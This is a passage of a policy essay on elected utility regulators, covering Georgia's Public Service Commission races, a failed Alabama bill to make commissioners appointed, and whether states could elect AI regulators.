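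Georgia shows how long voters can take to use that power. Republicans held every seat on its commission for almost two decades, and few people paid attention. The commission then approved six rate increases in two years, partly to pay for a nuclear plant that cost $35 billion, nearly twice its original budget. In November 2025, two Democrats defeated sitting commissioners and won 22 counties that Trump had carried a year earlier. Skibell interviewed a retired nurse who had voted for Trump three times but chose both Democrats because of her electricity bills. She had never heard of the commission until campaigners came to her apartment complex.

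There is only limited evidence that elections can reconcile populist voters with technical regulation. The county results from Georgia's Public Service Commission election don't show how many Trump voters switched and how many stayed at home, since it was the only statewide race that year. National environmental groups also spent millions of dollars on the race. A poll in PowerLines' *Georgia Elects Two New Public Service Commissioners Amid Growing Frustration* found that four in five Americans felt powerless over their utility costs, but the poll doesn't separate states with elected commissioners from the rest.

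Democrats won a majority on the commission that regulates Georgia Power in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power's regulator* (2026). Data centres were a major issue. Georgia Power had just agreed to supply an enormous new one for OpenAI, and the public could see only a redacted contract. Tom Sanders's *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait* (2026) reports that a Republican commissioner who had given up her seat to run for Congress now works for a company that builds data centres, so elections evidently don't stop people from moving between regulators and industry. Outside groups spent millions on utility commission races around the country, and Democrats won some of them in Republican states, according to Krugman's *Blue Wave Trickled Down to Little-Known Utility Commissions* (2026).

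Elections for utility commissioners have survived many changes of party, and the losers in Georgia gave up their seats. The most serious recent attempt to end them was in Alabama, where Republicans proposed to let politicians appoint the commissioners instead. The leader of the state senate said the aim was to protect against the "environmental extremists" who had "captured" Georgia's commission. The bill failed for lack of support. But elections can turn regulation into party politics. In February 2026, before the majority changed, Georgia's commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines against reconsidering a huge expansion of the grid for data centres.

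Besley and Coate's argument applies well to AI because hardly anyone chooses a president based on AI testing policy. But Congress could not simply create an elected national AI regulator, because the Constitution requires the president, the courts or heads of departments to appoint federal officers. States could elect their own AI regulators, and utility commissioners already make important decisions about data centres.

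An elected AI commissioner would also be easier to overlook, because voters would get no monthly bill like the one that finally made Georgians notice their regulator. AI companies would follow the race closely whether or not voters did. Leading the Future, the industry-backed political fund, started with more than seven times as much money as Floodlight traced to energy interests over a decade.
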